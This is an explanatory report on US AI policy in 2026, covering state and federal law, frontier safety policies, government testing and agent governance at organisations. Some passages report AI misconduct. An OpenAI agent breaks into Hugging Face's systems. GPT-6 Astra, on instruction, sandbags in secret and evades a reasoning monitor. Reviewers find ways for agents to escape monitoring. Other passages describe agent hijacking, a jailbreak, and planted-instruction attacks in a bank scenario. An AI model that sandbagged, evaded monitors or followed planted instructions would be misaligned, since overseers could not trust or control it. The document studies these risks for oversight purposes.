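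The penalties are small for these companies. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and a far smaller share for Google. Bad publicity, or a shareholder lawsuit that cites the violation, is probably a bigger deterrent.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft of a model's weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, nobody reported deaths or anything near $1 billion in damage. OpenAI might not have had to report the break-in under SB 53, although most people would call it a serious loss of control.

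Both laws leave room for federal standards. A large developer in California must describe how its framework takes account of national and international standards, so NIST's guidance is relevant even though the law doesn't make it compulsory. (Some other states give companies a legal defence if they follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.) California can also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least as strict as its own. A developer that declares it will follow that document, and does so, satisfies the state's reporting rules. No federal document is an obvious candidate yet, since Congress has passed no reporting law for frontier models and the secret federal review framework reportedly has no public reporting process.

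States can also use laws that are not specific to AI. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in their own courts. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, summarises the core claim as being that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT unfairly and deceptively by presenting it as safe while rushing its safety tests. A federal law against state AI statutes would not necessarily stop such cases, because they rely on the same kind of general consumer law that the FTC enforces.

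### Why an executive order cannot override a state law

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on state AI laws. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" makes compliance especially hard for start-ups.

Displacing state law with federal law is called *preemption*. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal statutes, treaties and the Constitution itself override conflicting state laws. An agency's regulation can also override them if Congress gave the agency the necessary power. A president's instruction to his own officials cannot do so by itself. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not make Texas courts set aside a state procedural rule, because neither Congress nor a treaty had given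 him that authority.

The order therefore works indirectly, by directing officials to sue states, withhold money and look for preemptive power in existing statutes, though most of that work is behind schedule.

| Instruction | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state laws | 10 January 2026 | Created; the department has backed xAI in two lawsuits |
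| Commerce Department list of burdensome laws | 11 March 2026 | Apparently unpublished |
| Conditions on states' broadband money | 11 March 2026 | Postponed |
| FTC statement on state laws and deception | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July, apparently not final |
| Federal Communications Commission proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after the list | Depends on the list |
| Recommendation for a federal statute | No date | White House recommendations published in March |

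#### The litigation task force

The attorney general's memo creating the AI Litigation Task Force gave it the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. One argument the memo suggests is that such laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. The Court did not accept that the law was unconstitutional merely because it affected farmers in other states. A state AI law that treats local and outside companies alike has a similar defence.

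In its first case, the department made a different argument. On 24 April 2026 it joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI over a Colorado law against *algorithmic discrimination*, meaning unfair treatment of protected groups by AI used for decisions such as hiring. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* reports that the department objected to an exemption for AI that companies use to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. The department argued that the exemption authorised different treatment by race or sex without the justification the Constitution demands.

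This was an equal protection claim, so a win would not have helped much against SB 53, which has no such exemption. It is also unclear how much credit the task force deserves. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's press statement did not mention the task force. Colorado had repealed the law by July, apparently before any court ruled on whether it was constitutional. The administration can fairly count the repeal as a success, but the state's politicians had been arguing over the law since they passed it in 2024.

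The second case concerns Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which adds realistic nudity to a picture of a person. The law sets penalties of $500,000 per violation. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that xAI sued on free-speech grounds on 27 July and that the Justice Department filed in its support. On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the law, finding "without hesitation" that the balance of interests strongly favoured the state (Law360, *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*).

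That ruling does not settle whether the ban is constitutional. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* attributes it mainly to xAI's delay of almost three months after the law was signed and to the lack of irreparable harm. xAI appealed the same day. The department's choice of case was odd, because the order exempts child protection from the preemption legislation it proposes, and a ban on fake nude images is among the easiest AI laws to defend in public. But the exemption applies only to that legislation, so the task force can still challenge laws that the White House has said Congress should leave alone.

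#### The list and the broadband money

The Commerce Department's list was supposed to identify the laws that the task force should challenge and the states that should lose money. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted in April that the 11 March deadline had passed. Without the list, other parts of the order are hard to carry out.

The money comes from a $42 billion broadband programme that Congress funded in 2021. About $21 billion remained after the first round of state proposals. The order bars states with laws on the list, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", from receiving *non-deployment funds*, the part of the remainder that pays for things other than building networks. That qualification matters because Congress holds the power to attach conditions to federal grants. The 2021 statute does not mention AI laws, so a state that lost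 money would have a good argument in court.

In March, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that runs the programme, postponed its decision so it could review comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). On 3 September it announced another round of network building instead. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) quotes the agency's promise to deal with other uses of the money "in subsequent guidance".

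That could take until June 2027. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) describes up to 97 days for refining the lists of homes, 90 for bidding and 90 for federal approval, or 277 days if the steps run consecutively. It also cites an outside estimate of $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion for the new round. On those figures, the administration would have about $12 billion to $15 billion left to use as leverage.

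Republican senators Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy joined Democrats in a letter demanding the delayed guidance, according to Keith (2026), *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*. Rural states with Republican leaders also want the money, so withholding it is a poor way to pressure California.

The order also directs every agency to assess whether it can attach similar conditions to its discretionary grants. A state that already has an offending law could keep its grant by agreeing in writing not to enforce the law while it receives the money. This might persuade a small state with a large research grant, but only if the state believed the agency had the power to impose the condition.

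#### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC's proposed statement comes closest to a real preemption argument. Companies that "alter or steer" a model's answers to comply with laws such as Colorado's risk deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The FTC reasons that customers expect the most accurate answer the model can give. By that reasoning, if a state law forces a developer to give a less accurate answer, the developer cannot comply without breaking federal law, so federal law overrides the state law.

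A weakness of the theory is that disclosure usually cures deception. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) attributes the legal risk to changes that a developer does not clearly disclose. If a state required a developer to adjust a hiring model so that it rejects fewer older applicants, the developer could obey both laws by telling employers about the adjustment, and there would be no conflict for preemption to resolve. The statement would also be only the FTC's reading of the statute, which a court could reject.

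Critics also object to the proposal's premise. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) argues that the proposal identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer, and that the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about what its model produces. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal because it believes the government should not decide what is true (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*). The proposal singled out a Colorado law that the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

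#### The effect on state legislatures

If the order was meant to deter states from legislating, it has mostly failed. *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026) cites a National Conference of State Legislatures count of 1,539 AI-related bills introduced in 2026 and 280 enacted. Many of these are probably minor, so the totals are a poor measure of the burden on companies.

But state lawmakers have moved away from broad laws that hold developers responsible for biased systems and towards narrower ones on children's chatbots, AI at work and catastrophic risk, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026). Levy mentions vetoes by governors who thought the earlier bills were too hard on the industry, and such vetoes began well before the order.

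### The bills in Congress

Congress can preempt state AI laws if its members agree on how to do it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The ban would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Later proposals have tried to offer something in exchange for preemption.

The most detailed proposal to pair new federal requirements with limits on state law is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill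 Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The draft would also write CAISI into law.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act clearly regulate model development, so the draft would probably suspend most of both. Minnesota's ban is harder to classify because it applies to a product people use, but a developer might have to retrain its image model to comply and could argue that the law therefore targets development. Companies and states would spend part of the three years in court over which laws target development.

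Other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups objected to the freeze on state laws. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Supporters can reply that federal audits would give the public more than California's law does, and would cover developers wherever they are based. Whether the audits are worth the freeze on state laws depends on the auditors, and the draft would let companies ignore their recommendations.

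On 23 July Obernolte introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader draft. It would set national requirements for risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. Its sponsors also want to avoid rules that vary by state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Separating frontier safety from the rest of the package makes sense, because members who disagree about chatbots or copyright may still support audits of the most advanced models.

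In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would have the Energy Department evaluate the most advanced AI systems. It would bar developers from releasing such a system without taking part in the evaluations, and fine violators at least $1 million a day. Republican Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would instead let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations, for two years at a time and up to ten years in total.

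None of these bills appears to have become law. Democrats take control of Congress in January after gains in the November elections, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act can reintroduce it then. A Democratic majority will probably demand more in return for overriding state laws, but the White House could still block a bill it considers too strict.

### Proposals to slow frontier development

Some of the strongest calls for federal law in 2026 came from people at the companies it would bind. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They worried that as AI systems do more of the research that produces the next systems, progress could become too fast for anyone to test the results.

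Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he outlined a law for frontier laboratories. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

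The power to block training would be the largest change, since SB 53, the RAISE Act and the June 2026 order contain nothing like it. Amodei's waiting period would also cover internal use, whereas a company can keep using a model for its own research during the June order's 30-day review. Outsiders cannot see internal use, which is a good reason to put evaluators inside the laboratories to check that companies observe the wait.

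David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge has some force because compliance costs can be harder for smaller companies to bear. If evaluators, audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales and 10% for one with $200 million. Large companies could also influence how the government defines a risky training run.

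But the waiting period would most burden the company with the strongest model, often Anthropic. A company trying to shut out competitors would not normally propose a delay that helps them catch up. Congress could also protect smaller developers with a revenue threshold, as California did. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore a good argument about how to write the law but a weaker one against having any law.

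Opponents also cite competition with China. CAISI estimated in July that the United States led by about six months, so a 90-day delay could use up half of that lead if Chinese developers kept working. The actual loss would be smaller because American researchers could continue working with their older models during the delay. But the loss could recur with each new generation of models, which is why the employees asked for an international effort.

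Others think Amodei's outline is too weak. The Future of Life Institute organised a statement in October 2025 that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Supporters of this view doubt that 60 or 90 days of testing would reveal whether a model far more capable than its testers is safe. They disagree with Amodei mainly about whether evaluators can find the danger in time. A short wait is enough if evaluators can, but otherwise even a longer one would not help much without better methods.

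### Antitrust law as a limit on coordination

AI companies could, in theory, agree to slow down without waiting for Congress, but even public support for a slowdown has led to a lawsuit. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for slower development from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

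Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The subscribers have to show an agreement, and similar public statements are weak evidence of one. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must allege more than parallel behaviour by competitors. Courts also generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. A call for legislation is therefore fairly safe, but a private promise to hold back a model for three months would not be.

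A good motive might not make such a promise legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. An AI company could argue that its case is different because a joint safety test improves the product, but an agreement to delay products looks more like the kind of restraint the Court condemned.

Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so the potential damages are large enough to make a company's lawyers careful. If a court found that ten million subscribers had each lost $60 in value over a year, the trebled damages would be $1.8 billion.

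Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which the administration dismissed as "moat-digging". Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

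Guidance would help with ordinary safety work. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance, by letter, that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan, such as sharing information about attacks or agreeing on a common test. The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to meet regularly on standards and could request such a letter. But it would not bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' suit. A waiting period set by statute would avoid most of the problem, because each company would be obeying the law and would not need a promise from its competitors.

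## How federal guidance enters organisations' internal governance

Most federal guidance on AI does not bind private organisations, so it has an effect only when someone inside an organisation acts on it. The few companies that build frontier models deal with government testers directly, and their own safety policies determine what happens after a test. Organisations that only use AI seldom deal with federal testers and usually encounter the guidance through a customer's contract, a state law, an examiner or an insurer.

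### Who decides whether a frontier model is safe enough

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published safety policies that share a basic design. Each company picks a few severe risks, defines how capable a model must be to make them worse, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model is that capable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets High and Critical capability levels for cyberattacks, for biological and chemical weapons, and for AI that improves itself. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists similar risks and adds harmful manipulation.

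A model's rating affects who can use it. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had added safeguards against dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it.

Companies decide for themselves whether to release a model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide. The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy gave the decision to its chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer", and Google's February 2025 policy relied on internal safety councils. CAISI can share its findings with these people, but it cannot decide whether a model is released.

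### What CAISI's tests have changed

CAISI's clearest success was with ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the center's staff found two software flaws in July 2025 that at first looked useless to an attacker because of other protections. The staff then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on any website they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

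Anthropic reported a similar experience in September 2025. American and British government testers had found a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of requests, and the company redesigned part of its safeguards to remove the underlying weakness. In both cases, the testers showed the company a specific flaw that its engineers could fix.

Capability tests have left less public evidence. In the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that CAISI received the version it planned to launch and another that refused fewer cyber requests. CAISI found GPT-5.5 better than earlier GPT models at hacking puzzles and at discovering flaws, but its experts saw only a "marginal increase" over an older coding model. The card's summary of CAISI's tests gives no scores, while its results from the British institute include success rates with margins of error, such as 90.5% (±12.9 points) on expert-level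 tasks within five attempts.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High rather than Critical for cyber risk, citing its own tests, in which the model failed to build a complete working attack on real targets by itself. CAISI's findings were consistent with that rating, so they gave the company no reason to change its plans.

Google has disclosed less about outside testing. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for involving outside parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves the choice to the company. Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Google did not name the outside organisations that tested Gemini 3, so outsiders cannot ask them whether Google described their findings fairly. Google signed its agreement with CAISI about six months after Gemini 3's release.

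### OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Astra is the best-documented recent case of a safety policy slowing work on a model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on tests from the previous few days, the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra where stricter security controls were not yet met. It also promised to have "relevant government agencies" and selected safety organisations test the model.

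OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra was Critical. The company had already delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It had also stopped some frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and it did not restart its largest paused training run until 28 August. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers.

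The Critical rating drew heavily on work by OpenAI's own experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how they gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and some standard tools, then let it work without advice. After 29 hours it had broken out of the browser's protections. The experts later noticed that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

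Irregular, a security company that OpenAI brought in, got a less alarming result. Astra solved 86 of its 226 hardest-to-fake challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still chose the stricter rating, Critical. The pauses in training delayed the company in a race with its competitors, which is a reason to doubt that it chose the label just to advertise a powerful model.

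OpenAI's explanation of 1 September does not cite any government test. The company's policy may have worked much as intended without one, or agencies may have sent results that the company kept private. In June, by contrast, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, although it already considered its safeguards sufficient. The public cannot trace either delay to a finding by CAISI.

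The Astra card also describes an experiment that should concern all outside testers. OpenAI's researchers told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitoring program that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all cases for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed in secret. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment does not show that it would do this on its own.

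This matters for CAISI because its evaluations assume that a model is performing as well as it can. A tester who sees only answers has even less evidence than OpenAI's monitor had. Access to the model's reasoning would help, but it can be incomplete. The British institute found that summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing for up to 80% of some long cyber tests.

### What outside reviewers add

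Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but a company has good reasons to be slow to declare that it has crossed such a threshold. The declaration can bring extra duties, and it reveals to competitors and regulators how fast the company is moving. The threshold applies if the speed-up is either observed or expected, so whether it is found to apply depends largely on who assesses the speed-up.

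On 5 November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had seen internal data not normally available to outsiders. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR judged that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

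Five days later, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR's work may have prompted the decision, though Anthropic could already have been preparing it. The two organisations still seem to disagree about how much AI has already sped up the research. METR thinks the effect is substantial, while Anthropic relied on the part of its threshold that concerns expectations.

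METR also reviewed how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, tested the system for three weeks with deep access and reported in October. They found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring. They also found that when their work began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model in training practises tasks and learns from its scores. A reader of the company's policies would have had little chance of finding this gap. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as Astra.

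These reviews depend on the company's cooperation. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The reason is plausible, but readers have to take METR's word for what the evidence shows. The companies also chose METR as their assessor, an arrangement that the Federation of American Scientists proposal would replace. METR's reviews show that an invited assessor can still reach unwelcome conclusions, but a company that dislikes them can decline to invite it back.

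Organisations also need to interpret outside measurements. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could handle tasks that would take people 11.3 hours if the model's shortcuts counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Whether the model exceeded a policy limit of 100 hours would therefore depend on how its shortcuts were counted.

### How voluntary guidance gains force

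The law firm Pillsbury advised financial companies to comment on CAISI's agent projects early, because NIST's voluntary frameworks often end up influencing what supervisors and purchasers expect.

For years, government contracts have made some NIST cybersecurity guidance compulsory. A clause in defence contracts requires contractors that handle certain sensitive information to follow NIST's SP 800-171. In October 2024 Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle allegations that it had not met such requirements in contracts with the Defense Department and NASA. The allegations fell under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for federal money; NIST itself cannot fine anyone. Contracts could make NIST's AI guidance compulsory in the same way. California's governor took a step towards this in 2023 by ordering state officials to base their guidelines for buying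 generative AI partly on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF).

State law can reward companies for following federal guidance. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or a similar recognised framework. Following NIST's guidance helps a company much less if a customer or the attorney general finds the violation first. Companies may rarely need the defence, because the law mainly bans harmful uses that a company intends.

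Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination had a comparable defence for companies that found and corrected a violation while following the AI RMF. That defence ended when the state repealed the law in 2026. The weakness of this approach is that a defence has value only while the law imposes the underlying duty. A federal law that suspended state AI rules would therefore also remove a reason to follow federal guidance. Montana's 2025 law is more direct and requires operators that let AI control critical infrastructure to write a risk policy that considers NIST's framework or a similar one.

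Supervisors visit firms regularly and, unlike courts, don't need to wait for harm. In December 2023 the association of state insurance commissioners adopted a model bulletin directing insurers to have a written programme for their AI systems. It lists the AI RMF as a framework they may use, and many states have issued the bulletin. An insurer can choose another method, but must then explain it to an examiner who already knows NIST's. National banks face similar pressure from the Comptroller's examination framework, although its controls are only examples.

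Insurers also influence how their customers govern AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in 2025, insures AI agents and offers audits against its own standard, which draws on the AI RMF. Standard policy wording available since January 2026 lets American insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. Companies that lose this cover have a reason to buy a separate policy for AI, and the insurer can ask for test results before selling one.

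Business customers can make similar demands of their suppliers. Workday, whose software helps employers choose among job applicants, obtained an outside assessment of its AI governance against the AI RMF in 2025. It can show the result to employers who ask how it controls its tools. At the time, applicants were suing the company over alleged discrimination by its screening software. The assessment does not settle that claim, because it covers how Workday manages its AI rather than what happened to particular applicants.

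Negligence law is the least predictable route. A court asks whether a company took reasonable care, and a published standard can be evidence of what reasonable care requires. People who sue over data breaches routinely cite NIST's Cybersecurity Framework as such evidence. A company that follows common practice can still be found negligent. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most of the industry did not supply them.

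In 2024, a Canadian tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, and the tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. The award was small, but the same reasoning would apply to a bank that gave thousands of customers the same wrong answer.

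Regulated companies and government suppliers have the strongest reasons to follow federal guidance. A small shop that uses an AI agent to answer customers may never deal with an examiner, an AI insurer or a client that asks about NIST. The shop could still be sued, but its owner may not learn what reasonable care required until after harm has occurred.

### A bank's refund agent

Suppose a regional bank receives 2,000 emails a day about fees and card payments. It wants an AI agent to read them and refund customers who were wrongly charged. The table lists the federal document closest to each step and what it leaves to the bank.

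| Step | Closest federal document | What the bank must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | AI RMF; bank regulators' 2023 guidance on outside suppliers | Who may overrule the owner |
| Inventory | AI RMF | What counts as a separate system |
| Identity and permissions | SP 800-53 (security controls); NIST's 2026 token guidelines; concept paper on agent identity | How to apply them until NIST finishes a guide for agents |
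| Testing before launch | CAISI's draft AI 800-2 and its hijacking experiments | The pass mark |
| Spending limits | None | Every figure |
| Human approval | AI RMF, in general terms | Which refunds need approval |
| Logs | SP 800-53 | What to record about an agent's decisions |
| Incident response | SP 800-61 (general cybersecurity guide) | How to handle failures specific to AI |
| Shutdown | AI RMF | When to stop the agent and who does its work |

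The head of customer service owns the agent, but the head of security can stop it without asking. Their incentives differ, since the head of customer service will want to keep response times short. The bank is responsible for what the agent does, even if a vendor supplies it. The inventory entry records the vendor, the model version, the data the agent reads and the systems it can change.

The agent has its own account rather than using an employee's password. It can read incoming mail and the recent transactions of the customer who wrote, and it can request a refund. It cannot change an address, reset a password or add a payee. The payment system sends every refund to the account that paid the original charge. This rule may protect the bank more than a better model would, because an outsider who hijacks the agent cannot send the money to another account.

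Before launch, staff run the agent on 1,000 old emails for which they know the right outcome. They also send it 1,000 emails with planted instructions, such as a hidden order to refund every fee since 2020. If none of these attacks works, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level.

The tests should also cover refunds that the agent wrongly refuses. Under the federal Regulation E, a bank generally has ten business days to investigate a customer's report of an unauthorised electronic payment. If the agent filed an emailed report as an ordinary complaint, the bank could miss that deadline and break the law, even if the agent never paid a refund by mistake.

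Spending limits are the one step not based on a federal document. Suppose 300 emails a day lead to refunds that average $30, or $9,000 in total. The bank could let the agent pay up to $50 at a time and $15,000 a day, and send larger refunds to staff for approval. If 40 refunds a day need approval and each takes five minutes, one employee could handle them in less than half a day. With these limits, a hijacked agent could pay out at most $15,000 before someone looked into it.

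The payment system has to enforce limits on an AI agent's spending, because an attacker may persuade the agent to ignore limits that appear only in its instructions. NIST could not sensibly set dollar figures for every bank, but it could recommend that every agent with access to money have a spending limit enforced outside the model, as the Frontier Model Forum suggested to CAISI.

For each refund, the log records the email, the agent's identity, the model version, the amount and the name of anyone who approved it. Staff keep the log where the agent cannot edit it. If complaints rise after the vendor updates the model, the bank can find every refund that the new version handled. Because the emails are private, the bank has to restrict who reads the log and delete old entries.

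Suppose the agent reaches its daily limit by 10 a.m. one day. Security staff cancel its access token, route new mail to employees and search the log for a common pattern. A federal rule requires banks to notify their regulator within 36 hours of determining that they have had a sufficiently serious computer-security incident. Losing $15,000 would almost certainly not qualify, but an attack that stopped the bank from serving a large share of its customers would.

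A bank can switch the agent off in seconds, but people must then handle the emails that keep arriving. At four minutes each, 2,000 emails would take about 133 hours, a full day's work for nearly 17 people. If the bank dismissed those people when it bought the agent, it will hesitate to switch the agent off, even when its policy allows a shutdown. A practice shutdown would reveal this problem before an emergency.

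### How many organisations do this

Surveys suggest that many organisations have begun to work on AI governance but far fewer check their own controls. In a 2025 survey by the International Association of Privacy Professionals and the software company Credo AI, 77% of organisations were working on AI governance, which can mean anything from a first meeting to a finished programme.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* for 2025 studied 600 organisations that had suffered a breach and found that 63% had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. Of those with a policy, 34% regularly checked for AI tools that staff used without permission, which implies that about one in eight of the organisations studied had a policy and made these checks. The sample is not typical because it includes only breached organisations, and the figures are more than a year old.

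According to the same report, 97% of organisations whose AI models or applications had been breached lacked proper access controls for AI. There is no comparison group, so this doesn't show that the controls work. If 97% of organisations without a breach also lacked them, the figure would be no evidence of their value. IBM also sells security products, so it has an interest in the conclusion that controls work.

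It is unclear who uses the AI RMF, so nobody can establish its overall effect. NIST's older Cybersecurity Framework had the same problem. In 2022, eight years after NIST published it, the Government Accountability Office reported that federal agencies had determined the extent of its use in only three of 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Without knowing who used the framework, nobody could establish whether it reduced attacks across the economy.

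The evidence for individual controls is better. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers about their security with their later claims. Organisations that had hardened their computers, for example by removing unneeded functions, were more than five times less likely to have a cyber incident. Careful organisations probably do many other things right, so hardening may not explain the whole difference. Once insurers have enough claims involving AI agents, they could run the same comparison, for instance to check whether spending limits enforced outside the model reduce losses.

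Until then, the main danger is paper compliance. The refund bank could complete its file within a week by buying a template, filling in an owner's name and attaching the vendor's test report. An auditor who only read the file would approve it, but would learn much more by sending the agent a planted instruction or asking staff to switch it off that afternoon. It would also help to ask which launches the bank had delayed or cancelled because of a test. If the process has never changed a decision, every system may have been safe, but that becomes hard to believe after a few dozen systems.

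Written commitments still have some value when practice falls short of them. An employee can cite them when objecting to a launch, and a court or an examiner can compare them with what happened. But this also gives companies a reason to promise little, so that they are less likely to be caught breaking a commitment. Bank supervisors can counter this by asking for specific controls, which a bank cannot avoid by writing a vaguer policy.

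### "Super intelligence" in company policies

Since September 2026, organisations have also had to translate between the federal term "SI" and the "AI" in their own policies. Wiley Rein expects "SI" to appear in federal solicitations and purchasing documents.

Most of the trouble will be clerical. For example, an employee who searches for new federal guidance on "AI agents" may miss a document with "SI agents" in the title. Contracts carry a larger risk. A federal customer might ask a supplier to certify that a service uses no "super intelligence". A manager who takes the term to mean machines smarter than any human might sign at once, but the federal definition covers ordinary AI, so the certificate could be false.

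The confusion can also make a commitment seem broader than intended. A company might have promised its investors never to build superintelligence, as researchers use the word. Under the federal definition, that promise would rule out nearly everything the company sells.

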